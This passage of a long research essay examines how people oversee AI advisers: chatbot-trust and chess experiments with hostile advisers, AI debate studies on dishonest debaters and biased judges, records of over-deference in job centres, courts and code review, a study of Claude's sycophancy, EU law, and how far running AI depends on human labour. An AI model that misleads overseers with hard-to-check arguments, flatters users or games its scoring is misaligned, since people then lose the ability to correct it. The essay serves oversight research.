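| Often asked, no pay or feedback | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Rarely asked, with pay and feedback | 69.2 | 59.9 |
| Often asked, with pay and feedback | 84.8 | 40.6 |

The people who rarely asked were well protected from a bad chatbot, but they gave up most of the benefit of a good one. With pay and feedback, they solved about 65 per cent of the puzzles overall. If the chatbot had been right 98 per cent of the time, people who often asked would have solved about 84 per cent at the same rates. This comparison is rough because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, but it suggests that people who generally distrusted AI would lose much of the benefit of good advice and face strong pressure to abandon that policy.

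Both kinds of mistake help explain an older result. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding the AI tended to help when the person was better, but adding the person tended to hurt when the AI was better. The AI systems in those experiments are now several years old, but Shaw and Nave's participants also did worse than the chatbot on the puzzles it got right. They solved 71 per cent of them, and would have solved them all by copying its answers.

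People would usually be right to stop overruling an AI that is better than they are, but then no one would be left who might catch rare dangerous advice. A manager who looked only at average performance would miss this risk.

### Chess with a friendly or hostile adviser

Chess is convenient for studying this problem because computers have long played better than any human, and anyone can use a program to check afterwards whether a piece of advice was good. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment in which a player gets a single adviser that is much better at chess than she is. The adviser tries either to help her win or to make her lose, and she knows the odds of each but not which kind she has. A hostile adviser is likely enough that ignoring all of the advice would be better than following all of it,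 so she can benefit only by being selective.

Miller and colleagues suggested starting with AI systems in every role. An advised player, a friendly adviser, a hostile adviser and an opponent would all learn from huge numbers of games, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. People could later take the place of the advised player. To show whether the advice made any difference, the advised player would choose a move before hearing it, and could then only keep that move or switch to one the adviser had suggested. The most important result would be the minimum probability that the adviser was friendly at which the player would listen at all. A minimum of 40 per cent would be worse news for people who hope to use oracles than a minimum of 20 per cent.

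A player should sometimes follow advice that is probably hostile, even if she can't evaluate it. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and her adviser knows which one but has only a 20 per cent chance of being friendly. She wins one time in five by following the advice and one time in ten by guessing. The same goes for a player about to lose, since bad advice can hardly make her position worse. Others in desperate situations, such as a patient with no treatments left or a government losing a war, could likewise have good reason to follow an AI they distrusted.

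A hostile adviser would have difficulty misleading the player. She would stop listening if it suggested an obviously bad move, but if it suggested too many good ones to win her trust, she might reach a position she could win without help. It would need to find moves that look good to a human but fail several moves later, which requires understanding people as well as chess. A friendly adviser would also have difficulty persuading her, because a hostile one could make all the same arguments and the best moves sometimes look bizarre to people. It might have to suggest a weaker move that she would accept. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that the sequences chess programs recommend are often too hard for most players to follow. A player who accepts only the advice she understands is therefore safer, but she benefits less from the adviser.

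The paper is only a proposal. Members of the online forum LessWrong later tried something similar with human advisers, but played only two games. *Deception Chess* describes one of them, in which a fairly weak player called Alex had three advisers, all about 700 rating points stronger. One was honest and two were secretly trying to make Alex lose. The opponent was a computer program somewhat weaker than the advisers. Alex won, but afterwards named one of the dishonest advisers as the honest one, with 70 per cent confidence.

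Alex had judged each move on its merits without trying to work out whom to trust, and had avoided risky positions even when the advisers strongly recommended them. This caution led Alex to reject a suspicious-looking sacrifice, suggested by the honest adviser, that would have led to an easily won position. At another point, one of the liars invented a danger to discredit the honest adviser's favourite move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had kept Alex from a possibly decisive mistake. The same liar had given mostly good advice, planning to exploit Alex's trust later, and thought he would probably have succeeded if the opponent had held out for another 15 moves.

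In the other game, a beginner with stronger advisers lost. He was short of time and followed a dishonest adviser's suggestion to capture a piece, although the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder, and he lost his queen. The advisers could explain little to him beyond the next move or two, so they argued from general principles, which the dishonest advisers could do just as well as the honest one. The organiser thought this game was a poorer test because the beginner was short of time and confused about how to write down moves. A reader replied that people taking advice from a far more capable AI would also be hurried and confused.

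Two games are too few to show how often honest advice would win, but they suggest that the result depends on the gap in skill, because Alex could see independently why some moves were good and the beginner mostly could not.

### What a rival adviser adds

The main reply to these worries is that people need not outthink an adviser alone if an equally capable rival can expose its mistakes. Suppose the person who is right 80 per cent of the time now has two advisers, each right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They both give the same wrong answer only once in 2,500 questions. They disagree on 3.9 per cent of questions, and since neither is more reliable, her judgement should decide. If she decides 80 per cent of these correctly, the overall error rate falls from 2 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, whereas using her judgement against a single adviser usually did harm.

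But two copies of one model would often be wrong on the same questions, and two misaligned systems might both have a reason to keep quiet about each other's deceptions. She must also be able to judge between the two advisers, and the questions on which two excellent advisers disagree are probably harder than average.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each is rewarded for winning. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because the debaters can narrow the dispute to something she can check. If one AI claims that a 300-page report shows a bridge is safe, the other can point to the one table where the load is too high, and the judge has to read only that table. Supporters expect honest debaters to win because they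 think it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. But a dishonest debater might make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent couldn't show the judge where it goes wrong. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They often assign the answer, so that the AI argues for a wrong one half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people deciding whether to accept an AI's answer are often in the same position as these judges, because they hear from one model and no opponent. It adds that many of the human judges' mistakes in a 2023 experiment happened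 because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

### Experiments on debate

Judges in these earlier experiments did better with debate than with a single consultant. But the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so part of the benefit may have come from reading the quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the text too. This matters for advisers who are better at reasoning, because showing people the same documents doesn't enable them to draw conclusions as well as the adviser can.

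Debate has also helped people assess disputed facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed 70.1 per cent of claims correctly, and debate led to better judgements than consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found smaller benefits on unfamiliar topics. They had 507 people judge statements about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended different statements, one true and one false. Participants chose between the statements before and after the debate.

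| Percentage of correct choices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultant | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Debate, then a majority vote among judges | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, whereas the consultant did not. But guessing would have been right half the time, and the 58.4 per cent accuracy on related questions was not reliably better than that. The groups also started from different levels, so the comparison between debate and consultancy is only approximate. Suppose two advisers are each right 98 per cent of the time, and a person picks the right one in 58 per cent of their disagreements. The overall error rate would be about 1.7 per cent, only slightly below the 2 per cent from always following one adviser.

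Carro and colleagues found that combining several independent votes made the judges' answers more accurate, but letting people discuss the question before giving a final answer did not. Across the debates with human judges, 75 per cent of the choices that people made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all choices. Only about 28 per cent of choices were made with that much confidence, so relying on confidence helps mainly when people can postpone the other decisions.

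Debaters may also win by exploiting weaknesses in how people think. In some of the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used an argument designed to exploit a common bias. Judges wrote down their reasons in 196 of these debates, and sided with that debater in 121 of them (62 per cent). Some kinds of reasoning were associated with more accurate verdicts, but none protected judges from the bias. A more capable AI would presumably be better at finding such arguments, and an honest opponent would have to explain to the judge why they appealed to her.

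### Replacing the human judge

People could instead ask a trusted, weaker AI to judge the debate. Carro and colleagues tried this with several models and got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent correct. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this drop could have been due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem if the judges were too alike, so variety matters among the judges as well as among the advisers. The researchers told some of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic, then had the panel discuss each debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, 16.5 per cent of the judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer, while only 8.6 per cent of those who were wrong and outnumbered adopted it. In panels of different models, 11.1 per cent gave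 up the correct answer and 27.8 per cent adopted it.

Elasky and his co-authors studied why debate sometimes fails. They had one AI propose a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a second AI (the critic) say whether it agreed and why, and a weaker AI (the judge) decide whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of the five combinations of models they tried and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims, for instance by working through an input on which the program was supposed to fail. In those three combinations, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

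In one of the other combinations, the judge worked through the problem itself less often when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had done so in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Shaw and Nave's participants similarly skipped easy checks, although five combinations of models are too few to establish a general rule. Further replies added little to the benefit of the critic's opening objection. If the same is true of people, a sceptical second opinion might help them about as much as a full debate.

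The best format may also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI systems work through their disagreement together before reporting to an AI judge. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better on average with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. This is encouraging for people much less capable than their advisers, but collaboration protects them less than rivalry does, because advisers that share a fault could agree on a wrong answer.

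Debate may be more useful for training an adviser than for helping people decide whether to follow its advice. Carro and colleagues describe work by Kenton and others, apparently *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), as the first evidence that training through debate makes models less likely to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They also mention an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. If debate training makes advisers more honest, people will get bad advice less often, but they won't be any better at recognising it.

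*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a protocol that depends less on the judge's impressions. It keeps a single adviser, but a person accepts the answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance were 10 per cent and the checks were independent, three of them would let through one false claim in 1,000. This would protect people far better than the judges in these experiments could, but only on questions for which such checks exist. They exist for code, which a programmer can test on many inputs before using it, but not for a government's decision to go to war.

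## Records of people who were free to overrule a program

People in an experiment can reject a program's answer with few consequences. At work, someone who overrules a program may have to explain the decision to a manager while a queue builds up. Governments, firms and researchers have kept some records of how people at work use their freedom to overrule programs. These programs are much weaker than the AI advisers that people worry about. Even so, some staff almost never overruled them, while others did so often and mostly made things worse.

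### Job centres in Poland

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, 2020) describes a computer program that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people by how employable they seemed. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers. Some questions sounded open but had a fixed list of answers. One, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 options, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. The program turned the answers into a score and used it to assign 2 per cent of people to profile I, 65 per cent to profile II and 33 per cent to profile III. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and people in profile III had the poorest chances of getting any.

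Clerks could change the profile, but reportedly did so in only about 0.6 per cent of cases. The program was probably wrong more often than this, because *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that it failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people was unreliable, and the designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis.

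AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the government's plan to scrap the scheme, cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. This suggests that many clerks followed a program they didn't believe in, although the evaluation counted job centres rather than individual clerks.

The usual explanations are that clerks had too little time for each case, feared trouble with their superiors, and assumed that a computer was more objective than they were. The scheme's purpose probably discouraged them too. Critics had complained that the previous system gave clerks too much discretion, so people were treated differently in different places. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that supporters presented the new program as a way to standardise assessments. A clerk who often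 changed the result would have brought back the variation that the program was meant to remove. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the government also kept the scoring rules secret, which must have made it harder to show that a particular score was wrong.

The 0.6 per cent may understate how often clerks resisted. A clerk who wanted a different result could have picked another of the 22 answers without the records showing an override. The scheme ended because of a court ruling, not because clerks refused to apply it. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Court, arguing that parliament should have decided which data the program could use. The court agreed in 2018, and the government dropped the scheme in 2019.

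### Judges in the United States

Many American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. Judges have been much more willing than the Polish clerks to depart from the program's recommendations.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences than before to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But they also systematically departed from the recommendations, and the scores led to no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Reliance therefore doesn't always grow with use, at least when the program does nothing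 to encourage it.

The judges' treatment of young defendants helps explain the pattern. Young people reoffend more often, so their scores were high, but judges tended to be lenient with them, traditionally because they consider the young less to blame. Whether that should reduce a sentence depends on what sentences are for, which even a perfect prediction of crime would not settle. A judge who overrides a score for this reason has a good claim to decide the question, even if more crimes follow.

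Bail decisions are a better test of whether people can spot a program's mistakes, because the judge's task is closer to the program's. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines such decisions in one US city, using data that begins in October 2016. Comparing the judges with the program is difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers developed statistical methods to estimate how accurate the judges' decisions were.

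One study found that 90 per cent of the judges it examined did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. These judges had plenty of independence, but they used it in the wrong cases. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less strongly to striking events.

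A court could improve its average results by taking the right to override away from every judge, but it would lose the good overrides made by the 10 per cent who used the right well. It could instead keep the right only for judges with good records. That is possible for bail because a court makes thousands of similar decisions and learns the outcomes of many of them, but nobody could build such a record for advice that is dangerous once in a decade.

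### Why the clerks complied and the judges did not

The two cases differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but blame is probably part of the explanation. Suppose a clerk is 70 per cent sure that the program has put someone in the wrong profile. Changing it would probably benefit that person. But the clerk would be responsible for a wrong change and not for a program error she left in place, so a clerk who was worried about her job would leave the profile alone.

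The economist Albright found evidence that judges respond to blame as well. Kentucky's bail judges could already see risk predictions when the state began to attach recommendations to them, advising lenient bail for defendants below a certain level of risk. The recommendations added no new information about the defendant, but they increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a defendant commits a crime after being released, the judge has to defend herself unless she can point to a recommendation she followed.

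Other differences probably made it easier for judges to overrule a program. Judges have secure positions, and the public expects them to use their own judgement, while clerks have a supervisor and a procedure to follow. Judges also hear from lawyers about circumstances that a score leaves out. Clerks met the unemployed people in person, but the form gave them few ways to record what they learned. Lack of time is less of a difference, because many bail hearings last only a few minutes.

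An employer can change most of these conditions. It can give staff more time, promise not to punish reasonable overrides, or make them give reasons for following the program as well as for overriding it. Such changes would have helped a Polish clerk who could see that a classification was absurd. They would help less where the program is more capable than the person checking it, because most disagreements then come from the person's mistakes. Someone with plenty of time and independence might still override it in the wrong cases, as most of the bail judges did.

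### Software that fewer people read

Software companies are the clearest case so far of people checking the work of current AI on a large scale. A developer submits a proposed set of edits to a program, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before the company merges it into the program. The reviewer can ask for corrections or reject it. When an AI has written the code, the reviewer is in much the same position as someone receiving advice, because the code has no effect on the product until somebody accepts it.

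*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company provided AI coding tools with no spending limit. By the end of the study period, it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

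| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, though AI may not account for all of the rise. He et al. compared developers with themselves before they took up AI, and with colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was a rise to 1.46 times the earlier level.

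The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. By rough arithmetic, the number of pull requests that got a written comment from a human reviewer rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully, but with twice as many to approve, they presumably read each one less closely.

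The researchers found no obvious sign of trouble in the company's data. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, as did the share that reversed an earlier change, which developers submit when something has gone badly wrong. Developers who had just merged AI-written code did not go on to submit bug fixes more often than new features. The researchers regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower or hidden damage.

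Sound code from the AI could explain these flat rates, but so could a decline in review. Reviewers who read less carefully reject less, so the share of changes merged can stay high even if the code gets worse. Reversals depend on somebody noticing a fault. Suppose that 40 of every 1,000 merged changes contain a serious fault, and that people later notice half of them and reverse those 20. If review then becomes so thin that 100 faulty changes get through, but people also understand the code less well and notice only a fifth of the faults, they again reverse 20. The records would look the same, although the program would now contain 80 unnoticed faults per 1,000 changes instead of 20. A fault hidden on purpose would be even less likely to show up.

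Studies of open-source software give a mixed picture of how closely people review AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. But people reviewed less than 30 per cent of pull requests from "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many AI agents at once, compared with about half at the start of 2024. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests produced by a person and an AI together were closed without any explicit review.

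Other results are more reassuring. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those written by people, although maintainers also merged them faster. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost nothing without review. Projects that do skip reviews seem to do so selectively. They merged 69 per cent of AI-written tests without review, but only 25 per cent of AI-written bug fixes. This is a sensible use of scarce attention if people can tell in advance which changes are dangerous.

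### What it costs to keep checking

The company could have kept commenting on 39 per cent of pull requests only if its reviewers had done nearly twice as much careful reviewing as they did, or if it had accepted fewer changes. Careful review was already slow. At the worst point, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 114 hours from the first edit to the end of review, up from about 63 hours before the increase. The company regained its overall speed mainly by letting more changes skip careful review.

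Its target also discouraged individuals from refusing. Management counted merged pull requests, so a developer who spent time looking for faults in a colleague's AI-written code had less time for work that counted. Refusing to use AI at all could have worse consequences. He and colleagues mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

Competition puts firms under pressure similar to that on the courier who can't afford to ignore his app. A company that checks everything releases new features later than a rival that doesn't, and the rival's hidden faults may do no damage for years or may mainly hurt its customers. So even managers who would prefer careful review may feel unable to insist on it. The pressure is weaker where mistakes appear quickly and are expensive for the firm that makes them, or where a regulator makes every competitor do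 the same checks.

This pressure arises whenever an AI produces work faster than people can read it, even if it is no better than they are at judging code. More training would help the reviewers only a little, because they lacked time. AI reviewers took over much of the checking, but this makes people's safety depend on one AI system detecting another's faults.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

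Clerks, judges and developers use programs that somebody else has built into their work, but people who consult a chatbot in private have no supervisor or quota and can stop whenever they like. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied how often such people seem to give up their own judgement. They used Claude models to classify about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

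They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really hers, or with actions that didn't fit her values. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
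| Value judgements | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

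In a typical case of the third kind, someone asks what to write to a partner, gets a complete message and sends it unchanged. They may ask again after each reply, for dozens of exchanges. Users in these conversations mostly asked for direction and seldom objected to it. Similarly, most distortion of beliefs came from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and little came from invented facts.

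The rates are rough. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of Claude's classifications were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The study also measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Somebody who asks for a draft and sends it unchanged may have known exactly what she wanted to say. Signs that people had acted on false beliefs were rarer, at 0.048 per cent of conversations, as were signs that they regretted something they did on Claude's advice, at 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always tell it.

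Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was below average only when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret. So people may like an answer that weakens their judgement until they see its results.

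This fits Oberman's assumption that people who defer to an adviser rate its answers more highly, but it doesn't show that deferring causes the higher ratings. People already inclined to trust Claude may both defer more and rate it more highly. The researchers also tested the kind of model that developers use in training to score answers by how much people would prefer them. They gave Claude 360 invented prompts designed to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, and used the scoring model to select the best of up to 32 answers. This didn't change the share of harmful answers much, so training on such scores might not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

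The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and his co-authors could not tell why. New models came out around then, but the people who chose to rate conversations may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

Nothing in the study suggests that Claude was trying to gain influence over anyone. The Polish program and the American risk scores could not have tried, because they only applied formulas. In all these records, people deferred to programs that weren't seeking deference. An adviser that wanted people to rely on it could presumably get more, but how much more can't be estimated from these cases.

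### When the law treats following advice as a decision

European courts have begun to consider whether people with the right to refuse a program's advice really use that right. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave that person a poor score. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

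The court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that sent the case to Luxembourg had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Luxembourg court also saw that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in people's protection, because the bank would be accountable for a decision based on a score it couldn't explain, and the agency that could explain the score would not be accountable for it. In effect, the court considered who had real authority over the decision, not just the bank's formal authority.

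On this test, a record like the Polish job centres' would be strong evidence that the program was making the decisions. The law still allows automated decisions in some circumstances, such as when a person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand that a human look at the case and can contest the result. The ruling gives limited protection against powerful advisers because it covers only decisions about individuals, so it wouldn't apply to an engineer approving a software change or a minister choosing a strategy. It might also lead institutions to override programs more often just to show that they are in charge, and the bail judges' results suggest that this could make decisions worse.

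Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to make it practical for people to overrule high-risk AI systems, including many of those used to assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

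The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties. For systems in listed areas such as credit and public benefits, they begin on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

The rules deal with some of what went wrong in Poland, where clerks apparently lacked the confidence and the standing to disagree. They don't set a minimum time per case or decide who takes the blame for a reasonable override that turns out badly, so an overseer could have every power that Article 14 requires and still approve nearly everything. The developer must also make sure that she can interpret the output correctly. That is realistic for a credit score, which she can compare with a person's income and debts, but it might be impossible for an adviser that reasons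 much better than she does.

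## How far AI still depends on human labour

Article 14 and the SCHUFA ruling concern people's power to reject a system's output. If people can't use that power, AI's need for their labour may still protect them. How long AI will need it depends on which kinds of work it takes over.

### The chain behind a running model

A large model is a file of numbers loaded onto specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). It stops running as soon as the chips lose power, and within minutes if they lose their cooling. Globaia's *AI Chain*, an online atlas, maps 109 stages in the supply chain behind those chips, from raw materials to finished services. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

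The times below are rough estimates of how soon a data centre would be in trouble if everyone in one job stopped work while everyone else carried on.

| Link | What people do now | When trouble would start |
|---|---|---|
| Grid control | Match supply to demand, reroute power after faults | Hours to days |
| Power stations | Run and maintain the plant, bring in fuel | Days to weeks |
| Power lines | Repair damage from storms, accidents and wear | At the next serious fault |
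| Cooling | Fix pumps and leaks, treat water, change filters | Weeks to months |
| Failed hardware | Replace broken chips, cables and power supplies | Months to years, gradually |
| Chip fabrication | Maintain the machines, adjust the process | Years, once spare chips run out |
| Mining and transport | Extract and refine materials, move fuel and parts | Days for fuel, months or years for chip materials |

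If the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for a few minutes while its diesel generators start. Operators usually keep enough diesel on site for half a day to a few days, and then a driver has to bring more. A site with its own solar panels and batteries would need no fuel deliveries, but few large data centres could run on those alone.

Even a very large data centre may have a permanent staff of only a few hundred, including guards, electricians and technicians. Most of the labour AI depends on is further back in the supply chain, where withdrawing it would take longer to have an effect. A chip plant without staff would soon stop producing, but models already running elsewhere would not be affected until they needed new chips.

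### How often the hardware fails

When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to figures Meta published in 2024. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Meta job that used about 32,000 GPUs. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78 per cent of them. Assuming eight GPUs to a server, it stopped about every two and a half hours, but had roughly 40 per cent fewer interruptions per server than the Llama 3 job. The researchers expect a job on 100,000 GPUs to fail every 18 minutes, nearly nine times as often as the 32,000-GPU job, with about three times as many GPUs.

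Software handles most of these failures without human help by finding the faulty server, removing it and restarting the job on a spare. When the researchers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, their diagnostic tool identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time. They also developed a training method that shortens the pause after each failure from 10 minutes to 3. On a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, the method raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent.

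People still had to deal with corrupted calculations, in which a chip gives wrong results without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion numbers had suddenly become enormous.

*From Detection to Recovery*, by the software company Lablup (2026), describes a smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. Repeated automatic restarts got training running again in 4 of 12 cases, with a typical downtime of 1.9 hours. Manual recovery succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time, with a typical downtime of 3.3 hours. The comparison suggests that much of a technician's work in a data centre is already routine enough for software, though four successes are weak evidence and people may have been left with the harder cases.

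Removing a broken server from a job doesn't repair it. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the manufacturer. At those rates, if every failure were permanent and no machines were replaced, a cluster would have 54 to 78 per cent of its machines left after one year and 16 to 48 per cent after three. The real decline could be slower, because some faults clear when the job restarts. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 per cent in a study of a 256-GPU system. But machines also tend to fail more often as they wear out.

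All these failure counts come from training, which is fragile because thousands of GPUs have to work in step. An AI adviser in daily use is much sturdier because each copy of the model needs only a few servers, so when a server breaks, the other copies keep answering. Without human upkeep, its chips could probably last for years, but its power supply might last only days or weeks. In the short run, AI therefore depends more on the people who run power stations and repair power lines than on chip engineers.

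### Mental work and physical work

AI is taking over mental work much faster than physical work. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people supervised the research, so the figures don't show that a quarter of it could have gone ahead without people. A model can also go on answering questions without further research, which it needs only to improve, but it still needs repairs to keep running.

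Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three stages in the automation of any sector. At "adequacy", machines could produce something without people, however little. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. Farming has not reached even the first stage. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can grow, but they would produce nothing without farmers.

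Cotra applies these stages separately to AI research and to AI production, meaning all the chip plants, power stations and other industry that AI needs. She thinks research is very close to adequacy but probably not there yet. If agents had to do all of it, she expects they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Production is much further off, because it includes mining, electrical engineering and chip manufacture. She thinks AI systems that had taken over research would learn these skills quickly, and the main task left would be to build enough machines for them to operate.

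An AI can also reduce its need for skilled people before it has any machines of its own to do physical work. A technician who replaces a power supply has to work out what is wrong and then do the repair. If an AI can diagnose the fault and explain each step, the repair still needs a person, but almost anyone can do it, which makes that person much easier to replace.

### What humanoid robots could do in late 2026

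Humanoid robots are the most obvious replacement for human hands. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments at more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. According to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site, Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000.

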